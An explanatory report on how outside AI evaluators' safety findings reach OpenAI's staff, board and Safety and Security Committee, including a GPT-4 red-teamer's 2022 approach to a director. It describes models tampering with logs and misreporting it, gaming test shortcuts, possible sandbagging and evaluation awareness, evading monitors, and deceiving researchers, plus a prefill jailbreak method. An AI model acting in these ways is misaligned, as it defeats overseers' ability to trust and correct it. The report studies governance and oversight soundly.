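# Can outside evaluators take safety concerns to an AI developer's board, trust or safety committee?

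## How an outside finding travels inside an AI developer

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI models let outside evaluators test them, often before release. An outside evaluator is a person or organisation, including a government tester, that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety arguments without being employed there. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as useful help with a biological weapon or with breaking into computer systems, and for signs that a model deceives the people who run it. They normally give their results to the developer's staff. The companies also have boards, committees, councils and in one case a trust that are meant to check management on safety. Whether a worrying result gets past the staff depends on the staff themselves, the evaluator's contract, and who above the staff has power to act.

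### Who the evaluators are

Developers recruit specialists, called red-teamers, to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 of them, with backgrounds in 29 countries, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Independent research organisations do longer and more technical work. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much a model can do on its own, and Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Both tested OpenAI's o1 model, and OpenAI reported their findings in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Governments also have testers, and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements with the US and UK AI safety institutes in August 2024.

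OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside assessment. In independent evaluations, outside teams apply their own methods to an early version of a model. For GPT-5, these covered areas including scheming, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory work, and some teams could read the model's written reasoning. In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's own tests. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI staff had retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders could repeat this expensive exercise, so OpenAI asked assessors to criticise the method. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had turned down the rest. In the third kind, subject-matter experts try out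 scenarios from their own field and fill in structured surveys.

A newer arrangement puts evaluators inside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo is sending six people for four months (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The four are writing for different readers. Apollo will publish two reports, while Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns.

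OpenAI says it invites outside assessors because they protect a company against confirming its own beliefs, catch blind spots and give the public grounds for trust. It offers all of them compensation that never depends on their results, and some decline it. But according to earlier research summarized in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers choose who receives access and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats.

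### What the contracts allow

Evaluators who see unreleased models sign non-disclosure agreements. They also usually accept publication review, the developer's contractual right to check, redact or block what they publish. OpenAI has released excerpts from its agreements, which define confidential information broadly to include the outputs of any model not yet public, the terms of the agreement, and the evaluator's own work product. The evaluator may not disclose this information to others and needs written approval before publishing. The excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court requires, and under one of them the duty of confidence ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy.

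These clauses mostly concern disclosure outside the company. The excerpts contain no term on whether an evaluator may take a finding to a member of OpenAI's board. A lawyer could argue that telling a director the company's own secret is not disclosure, but an evaluator who hopes for access to the next model may not want to risk it by testing that argument.

Later terms are more specific. In September 2026 OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time for the company to fix problems that assessors find before publication. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation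 with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the developer and evaluators agree on access rights before a review begins, because otherwise the developer could restrict access halfway through or keep evaluators from following up on a concerning result.

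### The bodies that oversee management

An oversight body here means any board, committee, trust, council or designated officer with a formal role in a developer's safety decisions. The full board of directors has the widest authority and can usually replace the chief executive. A board committee is a group of directors who oversee one subject, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can delay or halt model releases. A trust is separate from the board but influences it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, elects a majority of the company's directors. Internal councils, such as Google DeepMind's safety councils, consist of employees. A responsible officer is a single employee with a defined duty, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

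Membership matters because employees who sit on an oversight body may be judging their own work, and the chief executive can usually reassign or dismiss them. When OpenAI first formed its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, the members included the company's heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. OpenAI later made it an independent board committee. Outside members are freer to object, but they rely on others to tell them what is happening inside the company.

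A body's power doesn't depend only on who its members are. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of company leaders that reviews evidence of risk, can only make recommendations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also an employee, but approves risk decisions together with the chief executive. It therefore helps to check whether management can proceed despite a given body's objection.

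### One finding, step by step

Suppose a tester at a small nonprofit has two weeks with an unreleased model. In 6 of 50 runs of a software task, the model switches off the program that logs its actions, finishes the job, and reports that logging was on throughout. Release is eleven days away. This example is invented, but the rules below come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for risks of severe harm, and from related documents.

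The tester is the first person who can soften the finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that evaluators need good relations with developers to get access to future models, and that this may lead them to tone down critical conclusions. The tester also has an honest reason for caution, because without the model's written reasoning she cannot tell whether it meant to hide anything. She writes two pages, calls the behaviour serious and recommends postponing the release.

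The outside evaluator's report goes to a contact person, the employee who manages the relationship. The contact can pass it on the same afternoon, ask for more runs, or point out that advice on release dates is outside the agreed scope. Either of the last two responses could take a week, even if the contact is acting in good faith.

Even embedded assessors have limited freedom to talk to the company's employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied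 that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to more employees.

The safety team gets the two pages next and repeats the test on a newer version of the model. The logging program goes off once in 200 runs. Later training may have fixed most of the problem, or the team's setup may have differed from hers in a way that matters. The team has a lower rate to report, and it writes the documents that go to the people above it. Under the framework, staff compile a Capabilities Report from the results of automated tests plus any "noteworthy observations", and somebody on the staff has to decide which observations are noteworthy.

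The way OpenAI classifies a finding can also stop it here. OpenAI most closely tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Tampering with a log falls under "Undermining Safeguards", a lower-priority research category. If the model has reached the "High" threshold in one of the three tracked areas, OpenAI's argument that its safeguards work must still hold given the behaviour the tester found. The framework doesn't require this below that threshold.

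Accounts differ on who makes up OpenAI's safety team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the leaders for the separate risk areas all report to its head of safety. A finding that a model disables its own monitoring could concern several of those leaders, and under both accounts someone has to decide who handles it.

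Outside testers have a second way to report a finding to OpenAI, which also leads to the company's staff. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, covers safety incidents that outsiders discover as well as those that staff discover. Staff assess whether an event qualifies as an incident and how severe it is, then notify the "appropriate internal teams".

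The SAG now reads a report that condenses the tester's two pages into a paragraph. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. It can also bring the tester back in, because the framework allows it to seek independent expert opinion and include that in the analysis it considers. This could restore the missing detail, but the SAG decides whether to do it, and someone in the group would first have to suspect that detail is missing.

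The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. He appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. He can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework.

Above him is the SSC. Under the framework it has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports and information from OpenAI's leadership. The board may reverse a decision. OpenAI has also said that company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. So if the directors learn about the log tampering, they learn about it from the people whose decision they are supposed to check. By then the finding might be one line on a slide, which could be entirely accurate: rare tampering in external tests, reduced in the current version, monitoring added. A director could demand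 the tester's original two pages, and nothing in the framework forbids calling her, but the director would first need to know that the pages exist and that she recommended a delay in them.

This path from tester through employees to directors is the staff route. A direct route would let the tester put her finding before the committee without management passing it on. Escalation means taking a finding past its first recipients to someone with more authority, by either route. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, any employee can escalate formally by raising concerns about violations through a company policy, and can request a summary of test results and of the SAG's recommendation. Neither that framework nor the *Frontier Governance Framework* gives outside evaluators an equivalent right to address the SSC.

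A developer can also promise to report evaluation results to its own governing bodies, though its staff still choose the wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that an earlier Anthropic policy committed the company to sharing evaluation results with its board and its trust. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

OpenAI's chain may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. In September, OpenAI added in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for structured safety arguments during training, which would move some of the scrutiny to well before release.

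### Four questions for any case

Real cases are messier than the invented one. Four questions help to compare them: who may receive an outside finding, how it reaches them, what power they have to act on it, and what public evidence their action leaves.

Charters, policies and contracts show much about who has power and something about who may receive an outside finding. The route a finding takes is harder to establish. A committee can learn of the same result from a chief executive's slide or from the tester herself, and an announcement that it "reviewed external testing" would be accurate in either case. Public evidence includes system cards, published reviews, sworn testimony and press accounts. Companies seldom publish board minutes, so directors may have acted in private even when there is no public record of it.

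It is also easy to give an oversight body too much credit. If the SSC sees the line on the slide, it has been briefed but may have done nothing else. If engineers retrain the model until it leaves the logs alone, the finding has changed the model, possibly without any director hearing of it. The committee has acted on the finding only if, for example, it postpones the release at least partly because of the log tampering. Showing this requires a document or witness connecting the decision to the tester's report, since a postponement in the week after she sent it could also result from a shortage of chips.

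## The GPT-4 tester who went to an OpenAI director in 2022

In autumn 2022 Nathan Labenz, an outside tester of GPT-4, took his concerns past OpenAI's staff to a member of its board. Until that year he had run Waymark, a small company that makes video advertisements with AI. He kept the story mostly to himself until November 2023, when he told it publicly days after the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* is his written account, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, published a longer spoken one on its podcast. Nearly everything known about the episode comes from Labenz. He names nobody, and he admits that he has replayed the central conversation so often that his memory of it may be unreliable.

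### Two months on the red team

OpenAI gave Waymark early access to the model in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT, because Waymark had a record of giving useful feedback. Labenz soon used the model instead of a search engine, and he preferred it to seeing a doctor. When an OpenAI employee interviewed him as a customer and asked whether the model might help with knowledge work, he concluded that OpenAI had not understood what it had built. He asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI invited him to the red team.

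Labenz thought the testing project was poor. It had about 30 members, though he reckons only half were active, and few knew how to get good results from a language model. That took skill in 2022, because a badly worded request could make a strong model look weak. One tester reported no improvement over GPT-3. OpenAI's staff offered little guidance and told the testers not to run benchmarks. Labenz dropped his other work and tested unpaid for two months, 80 hours a week. For a while he wrote about half the posts in the testers' channel.

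He based his low opinion of the other testers largely on their prompting, and some of them had been looking for different things. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, told the Financial Times (2023) that the model gave prejudiced answers about particular groups. Another tester found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English.

The first version of GPT-4 that Labenz tested would do anything he asked. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. At this stage the scores rewarded only helpfulness, so the model tried to satisfy harmful requests as readily as harmless ones. When Labenz posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it proposed assassinating leading figures in the field, and it gave names and reasons when asked.

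Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a "safety" version of the model and told testers to expect it to refuse requests in every unsafe category. Labenz asked it how to kill the most people possible, and it refused. He then repeated the question and added the first few words of a willing answer, as if the model had already agreed to help. The model continued the answer. He says every simple trick of this kind worked within minutes. An OpenAI employee replied that the company could not reproduce the result, and Labenz responded with screenshots.

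Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's work on deploying GPT-4 until about the time of the first approvals for limited use, has since supported this part of the story. Labenz described his tests to Adler in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, the podcast Labenz now hosts. Adler agreed that the early refusals were "very brittle". He also said that OpenAI had not considered GPT-4 ready at that point, which suggests that at least some staff knew the safeguards were unfinished. The two men did not discuss the board.

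### From the staff to a director

Labenz told OpenAI that he supported launching GPT-4, saying the model was too limited to do catastrophic harm and its benefits would far outweigh its downsides. He was worried about later models because capabilities seemed to him to be growing much faster than OpenAI's ability to control them. He warned that without progress on safety, the next generation might be too dangerous to release.

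So he asked the red team's organisers what conditions GPT-4 had to meet before release, and what the company would do if it could not control a later model. They told him that GPT-4 would not be released in its current form and that they had a plan for its successors, but they could not share details. He said this put him in an uncomfortable position and he felt obliged to tell someone above them. According to 80,000 Hours, they neither encouraged nor forbade it.

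He did not know any directors. He consulted a few friends in AI safety research, and to get useful advice he told them roughly how capable the unannounced model was. They advised him to stay inside the organisation and approach the board of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI. They knew that some of its members were serious about safety, and one of the friends introduced him to a director.

Labenz expected the director to know the model about as well as he did, but she had only seen a demonstration and heard that it was good. She had not used it, although she was confident that she could get access if she wanted. He urged her to try it and then look into the gap between what the model could do and how well OpenAI could control it. She thanked him and said she would.

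Soon afterwards, the staff who ran the red team called him to a video meeting and removed him from the project. They had heard that he was talking to people outside OpenAI. He replied that he had spoken only to trusted friends and then a director, not to the press or the public, but the decision stood. He later worked out that their source was another tester he had consulted. He thinks that tester feared that spreading any knowledge of such a powerful system would speed up the race to build more of them.

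The director then wrote to Labenz that she had talked to the team, had learned that he was guilty of "indiscretions", and would take the matter forward internally. She also assured him that she would keep trying to make sure the company acted safely. Labenz writes that the staff had told her he was not to be trusted, but he was not present at that conversation. In the spoken version he reports only her message, so "not to be trusted" may be his reading of it. He considered going to a major news outlet or a member of Congress, and decided to wait.

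OpenAI had some grounds for complaint, because the tester had described an unreleased model to people who had no right to know about it. Its staff do not seem to have objected to his contact with a director itself. But he could reach the director only through those people, since OpenAI had given its testers no contact on the board. By his account, he went looking for one because staff would not answer his questions.

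### What OpenAI and the directors have said since

Neither OpenAI nor any director of the time appears to have replied publicly to Labenz's account of his removal. Their silence may mean very little. Helen Toner, who joined the board in 2021 and left after Altman's return in November 2023, told Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, recorded in 2025, that former directors still have confidentiality duties that do not bind former employees. She also had to consider that lawyers might compare her statements for small inconsistencies. In the same interview, Labenz remarked that they had last spoken while he was on the red team and she was on the board. Neither said that she was the director in his story, and at least two other women served on the board in that period.

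After the project, Labenz wrote to OpenAI's staff that showing testers alarming behaviour and then telling them nothing could radicalise some of them. The staff replied privately that they had learned a lot from the first attempt and would do some things differently.

By then he had begun to change his mind about the company. ChatGPT came out weeks after his removal and ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model. He tried his old prompts on it and found that its refusals held up far better than anything he had seen on the red team, though people broke them in many ways on the first day. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling more capable systems, and it joined other developers in committing to outside testing before release. Labenz came to think that he had seen a small part of the company's safety work at an early stage. In August 2023 he wrote to Rob Wiblin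 of 80,000 Hours that he could hardly imagine a better set of leading developers.

One of his findings had no apparent effect for a long time. He had shown that GPT-4 would act as a criminal trying to coax personal information out of a victim, even when the prompt said it would go to jail if caught. He reran the prompt on each new version and reported the result to OpenAI's feedback address, receiving thanks each time. The version released in November 2023 finally refused the blatant wording but still complied when he left out the references to crime. He had not publicised the example, partly to avoid helping criminals and partly because Waymark valued its place on OpenAI's website.

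### How much the board knew

OpenAI's board did not yet have a safety committee, and several directors at the time have since said that management told them too little. In May 2024, Toner said on a podcast that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She added that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes were working.

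The ChatGPT example has an innocent explanation. OpenAI's staff reportedly saw the launch as a minor research preview, and developers had been able to use the underlying model since March 2022. Toner's complaint about safety processes is more relevant to Labenz's case, because a director who wanted to check his warning would have needed accurate information about those processes.

Three former directors testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Toner repeated that the board had learned of ChatGPT from social media and said she was used to directors not hearing about things (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, said the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors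 had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication to the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

These witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. OpenAI argued that Musk's lawsuit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor of his own AI business. When Musk's lawyer told Altman that people he had done business with called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Still, the three directors agree that management left the board badly informed.

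Their testimony fits Labenz's account only in part. The director he met had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and believed she could get access if she asked, so management had not hidden it from her. Labenz blames her for not trying the model, and he also blames Altman if Altman failed to make clear that she needed to pay attention to it. A rule requiring management to tell directors more would have helped with any such failure by Altman, but it would have done little to get the director to try the model.

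Labenz also doubts that his warning led to Altman's dismissal a year later, though he suggests it may have had some early influence. Wiblin cautions that almost everyone involved denied that any specific disagreement about safety was the reason for the dismissal.

### Whom the director asked

Labenz found a direct route to the board, but it was informal and depended on whom he knew. His warning went no further than the first conversation, because the director asked OpenAI's staff whether she should listen to him. The people she asked ran the project he was criticising and had their own reasons to think badly of him.

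It was natural for a part-time director who had heard an alarming story from a stranger to ask the staff about him. They knew both him and the model far better than she did, and could also have told her, correctly, that he had seen only part of the company's work. But his discretion had no bearing on whether the safety version worked. Anyone with access could have checked that in a few minutes by typing his question, adding the opening words of a willing answer and seeing what the model did. She could also have asked to see his written reports, spoken to another tester or brought in an outside expert. She may have done some of this later, but her message to him mentions only the conversation with the team.

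His broader worry, that control might not be keeping pace with capability, was harder to check because it depended on OpenAI's plans, which the staff had refused to discuss with him. A director was entitled to ask about those plans, but she would have had little independent knowledge to help her judge the answers, and there was no imminent release she could delay while she did so.

Removing Labenz from the red team made an independent check even harder, because he could no longer test new versions of GPT-4 before release and so could not tell the director whether the safeguards had improved. Any later assurance would have to come from the staff. He has since called for government rules to stop developers from cutting off red teams that report concerns.

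No public document shows what the director did next. Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI launched ChatGPT on the weaker model because GPT-4's preparation and safety measures weren't ready. Neither he nor Labenz connects the decision to the board.

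## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the releases it delayed

OpenAI's board had no safety committee in 2022, when one of its directors heard Nathan Labenz's warning. The board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Two years later, the SSC's chair told a court that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. Which models he meant and what worried the directors are not public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether an outside evaluator's work influenced either request.

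### From Altman's committee to the nonprofit's

OpenAI's own managers made up much of the committee at first. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five OpenAI employees who worked under Altman were also members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The committee could only advise, and it had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board while the company was already training its next leading model. OpenAI also promised to consult outside experts, including two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, whom the company itself retained.

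Two more directors joined the committee that summer. Paul Nakasone is a retired US Army general, and Zico Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter's research includes automated methods for testing how robust AI models are, according to OpenAI's announcement of his appointment.

OpenAI took management off the committee when the 90-day review ended. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024), published that September, announced that the SSC would become an independent board committee, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Together with the full board, it could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee had already reviewed the criteria OpenAI used to decide whether its o1 model was fit to launch, along with the results of the safety tests. OpenAI did not say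 whether the directors had asked for any changes.

The committee's position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its business became a public benefit corporation, which can make profits for shareholders but also has a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring after securing 20 concessions, which the Not For Private Gain campaign (2026) goes through one by one. Staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the campaign's latest report. They regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but think the concessions preserved something important.

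Under the agreements, the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board. Its chair may not sit on the corporation's board, though he can observe that board's meetings. When the corporation's directors decide a question of safety or security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director who wants to hold back a profitable model therefore doesn't have to show that the delay is good for business.

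### What the committee can stop

On paper, the SSC has three powers. It oversees and reviews the company's safety and security practices in developing and releasing models. It has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions in this area. It can also require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.

The right of approval could matter most to an outside evaluator. If OpenAI needs the committee's consent for every major release, the directors have to look at every major model and have a natural time to read what outside testers found. If the committee only steps in when something seems wrong, the tester depends on somebody to alert the directors in time.

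The contract that would settle this is unpublished. Not For Private Gain presumes that OpenAI is complying with this part of the agreements, but says the company has disclosed nothing about the approval right, including whether it is still in place. OpenAI also hasn't explained what it counts as a safety or security matter. The critics ask, for example, whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. The nonprofit board has set out the scope of the committee's authority in a written consent, which is also unpublished. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that the committee's contractual rights would survive a public offering, which it reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner.

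OpenAI's own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, describes a weaker committee than the one the attorneys general negotiated. It gives the SSC only "oversight" of decisions that OpenAI's leaders make on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI wrote this in April 2025, before the restructuring. The policy calls for a review at least once a year, but by early September 2026 OpenAI had not updated the text to say that the committee belongs to the nonprofit or that it can require safeguards. An employee who checked the policy to find out who can stop a release would get an outdated answer.

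A right to review releases is also little use if management can decide that a release needs no review. Before the SSC existed, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine powerful models before release. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, his lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. Molo was apparently referring to a review by the joint board.

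Molo put this claim to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on nonprofit governance for Musk's side. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed facts that Molo still had to prove, so it is not evidence that Altman bypassed the review. Management could also try to bypass the SSC. The attorneys general's agreements make that harder, since it could breach a contract, but the directors would still have to find out about it.

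### What the directors hear, and from whom

The SSC gets most of its information from briefings by the company's leaders. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, covers the work of METR and Apollo Research in a separate section on safety practices and describes no channel from them to the committee.

OpenAI also promised in 2024 that the directors would receive regular reports on technical assessments, including those of models already in use, and would have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. This improves on what former directors described at the trial, because the committee can hear from people who work below Altman. A safety researcher who thinks a briefing left out something important may have a chance to say so. But an outside evaluator may be criticising these staff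 members' own tests, as in Labenz's case.

The same 2024 announcement included a recommendation to work with outside organisations on independent assessments of models. OpenAI listed this separately from the new committee, rather than having the assessors report to the committee. Its later rules for outside testing don't connect the two either. These include *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which gives advice on how to run tests and report the results.

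| Document | What it provides for outside evaluators | What it provides for the SSC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | The SAG can ask for independent expert opinions | Oversight of leadership's decisions |
| OpenAI, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, November 2025 | Terms for access, confidentiality, payment and publication | No stated role |
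| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | OpenAI "may solicit" their input, including opinions for the SAG | Sees material changes to the framework |
| OpenAI, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, May 2026 | Advice on test design and reporting | No stated role |

None of the four gives an evaluator a direct route to the SSC. Kolter could presumably ask to meet METR or read Apollo's full report, and may have done so, but an evaluator can't count on that.

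The *Frontier Governance Framework* has the most legal force of the four, because OpenAI uses it to comply with California's law on advanced AI. A developer that breaks its own framework can face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *Not For Private Gain* objects that OpenAI made weaker promises in this document than in its voluntary policy, where working with outside evaluators is part of the process. Because the provision says "may", it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken it, even if the company never asked an outside evaluator for an opinion.

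The framework also names a second oversight body, the directors of the subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited. For the purposes of European Union law, they oversee the most serious risks from OpenAI's models. They also see material changes to the framework. The framework does not describe a way for an evaluator to approach them.

Even an honest and competent summary can mislead directors about what evaluators found, as examples in OpenAI's playbook show. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a task would take a human if the model can complete it at a given success rate. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers who read the records found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the test, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A director who sees only the second number wouldn't know how much it depends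 on what counts as cheating, or that the model had cheated at all, which might worry her more than either number.

Apollo's findings on GPT-5.5 are even harder to summarise in one line. Its testers gave the model reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities, then checked whether it would deliberately do badly. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those runs, its written reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison runs, so it may have behaved well partly because it thought it was being watched. Telling a busy committee that there was "no sign of deliberate underperformance" would be fair but would leave out this reason to doubt the result.

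OpenAI recommends in the playbook that reports on outside tests contain enough detail for decision makers to understand what conclusions the tests support. It doesn't say whether the directors are among those decision makers, or whether they should receive the reports themselves.

### Two formal requests

Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 is the best available evidence of what the committee has done. According to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, he said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. Lopatto and Field (2026), reporting from the courtroom in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, also mentioned the two requests.

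This is sworn testimony from the person best placed to know, but he was describing his own committee's work in a trial where OpenAI needed to show that its nonprofit still took its mission seriously. OpenAI has published no minutes or correspondence to support his account. Still, it is reasonable to believe him, because a claim of two formal requests is modest and specific, and company records could contradict it if it were false.

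Kolter said the committee "requested" the delays, although it can also require them, and his phrase "sort of formally" could mean anything from a vote to a firm email. He did not say when the committee made the two requests. If both came before October 2025, it was acting under its older authority, and nobody outside knows whether it has used the powers that the attorneys general secured. The length of either delay is not public, and a three-day postponement to finish a test would be very different from two months spent retraining a model.

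The informal delays may be better evidence of how the committee works. Kolter's reference to a "final review" suggests that the committee routinely reviews at least some models. The directors also seem to read the material closely enough to notice what is missing, and to have been willing to delay a launch while staff supplied it. Earlier directors described the opposite when they complained about the launch of ChatGPT. A committee that often asks for more data could also ask for an outside evaluator's original report without any change to the rules.

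OpenAI has not named the models or given the committee's reasons, so it is unknown whether outside testing prompted either of the committee's two formal requests. The data that Kolter's committee wanted could have come from METR, a government institute, or OpenAI's own engineers.

The company has also said little about the committee's part in more recent decisions. On 3 September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that people inside and outside the company had tested how easily users could get around the model's safeguards. It also reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, but that its reasoning was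 harder to monitor. When told to sabotage certain tasks, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors.

The SSC probably considered such a release. The overview doesn't mention the committee, which may be normal for a short technical summary. As a result, though, the public can't tell whether the directors approved the launch, asked for changes, or only received a briefing.

### The model that OpenAI held back

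Later that month OpenAI decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at carrying out tasks without human help.

During internal testing, GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Gangwar describes the launch as cancelled, while Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls it a delay and places the decision within a wider industry push to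 slow the development of autonomous systems until safety measures catch up.

It can't be one of Kolter's two cases, because he testified more than four months earlier. The public explanation also doesn't depend on the committee or outside evaluators, since the problems OpenAI's own researchers found are enough to explain why the company held the model back.

The committee may still have had some influence. Managers who know that the directors can refuse a release have a reason to withdraw a weak case before presenting it. Such influence would leave almost no public trace, because the committee would never need to use its power. Public pressure, or concern among the staff about a model that lied to them, would have the same visible result.

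The decision also shows that a warning can stop a launch even if no outsider or director is involved, at least when it comes from employees who can repeat their tests and show the results to the people in charge.

### Part-time directors and a new member

Not For Private Gain's main complaint is that the SSC may lack the means to use its powers. The committee's members are part-time directors. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, to run its grants and general operations, and had not appointed a chief executive by early September. The critics found no public evidence that anybody there works on overseeing the corporation. The agreements require the corporation to give the nonprofit staff and resources free of charge, but the contract covering this is also unpublished.

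OpenAI would probably answer that the company already has the expertise. Lopatto and Field reported that Kolter said at the trial that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, in teams on areas such as safeguards, dangerous capabilities and training models to follow human values. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. It would be wasteful for the nonprofit to duplicate the work of 200 specialists, and directors of most companies rely on employees for technical advice.

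But those 200 people work for the management that the committee is supposed to check. Two or three analysts who answered only to the SSC could read outside evaluators' reports in full, call the evaluators, and tell the directors where a briefing differed from the reports. Evaluators would also have someone to write to. Without such analysts, a part-time director who received a difficult technical report might turn to OpenAI's staff, as the director in Labenz's story did.

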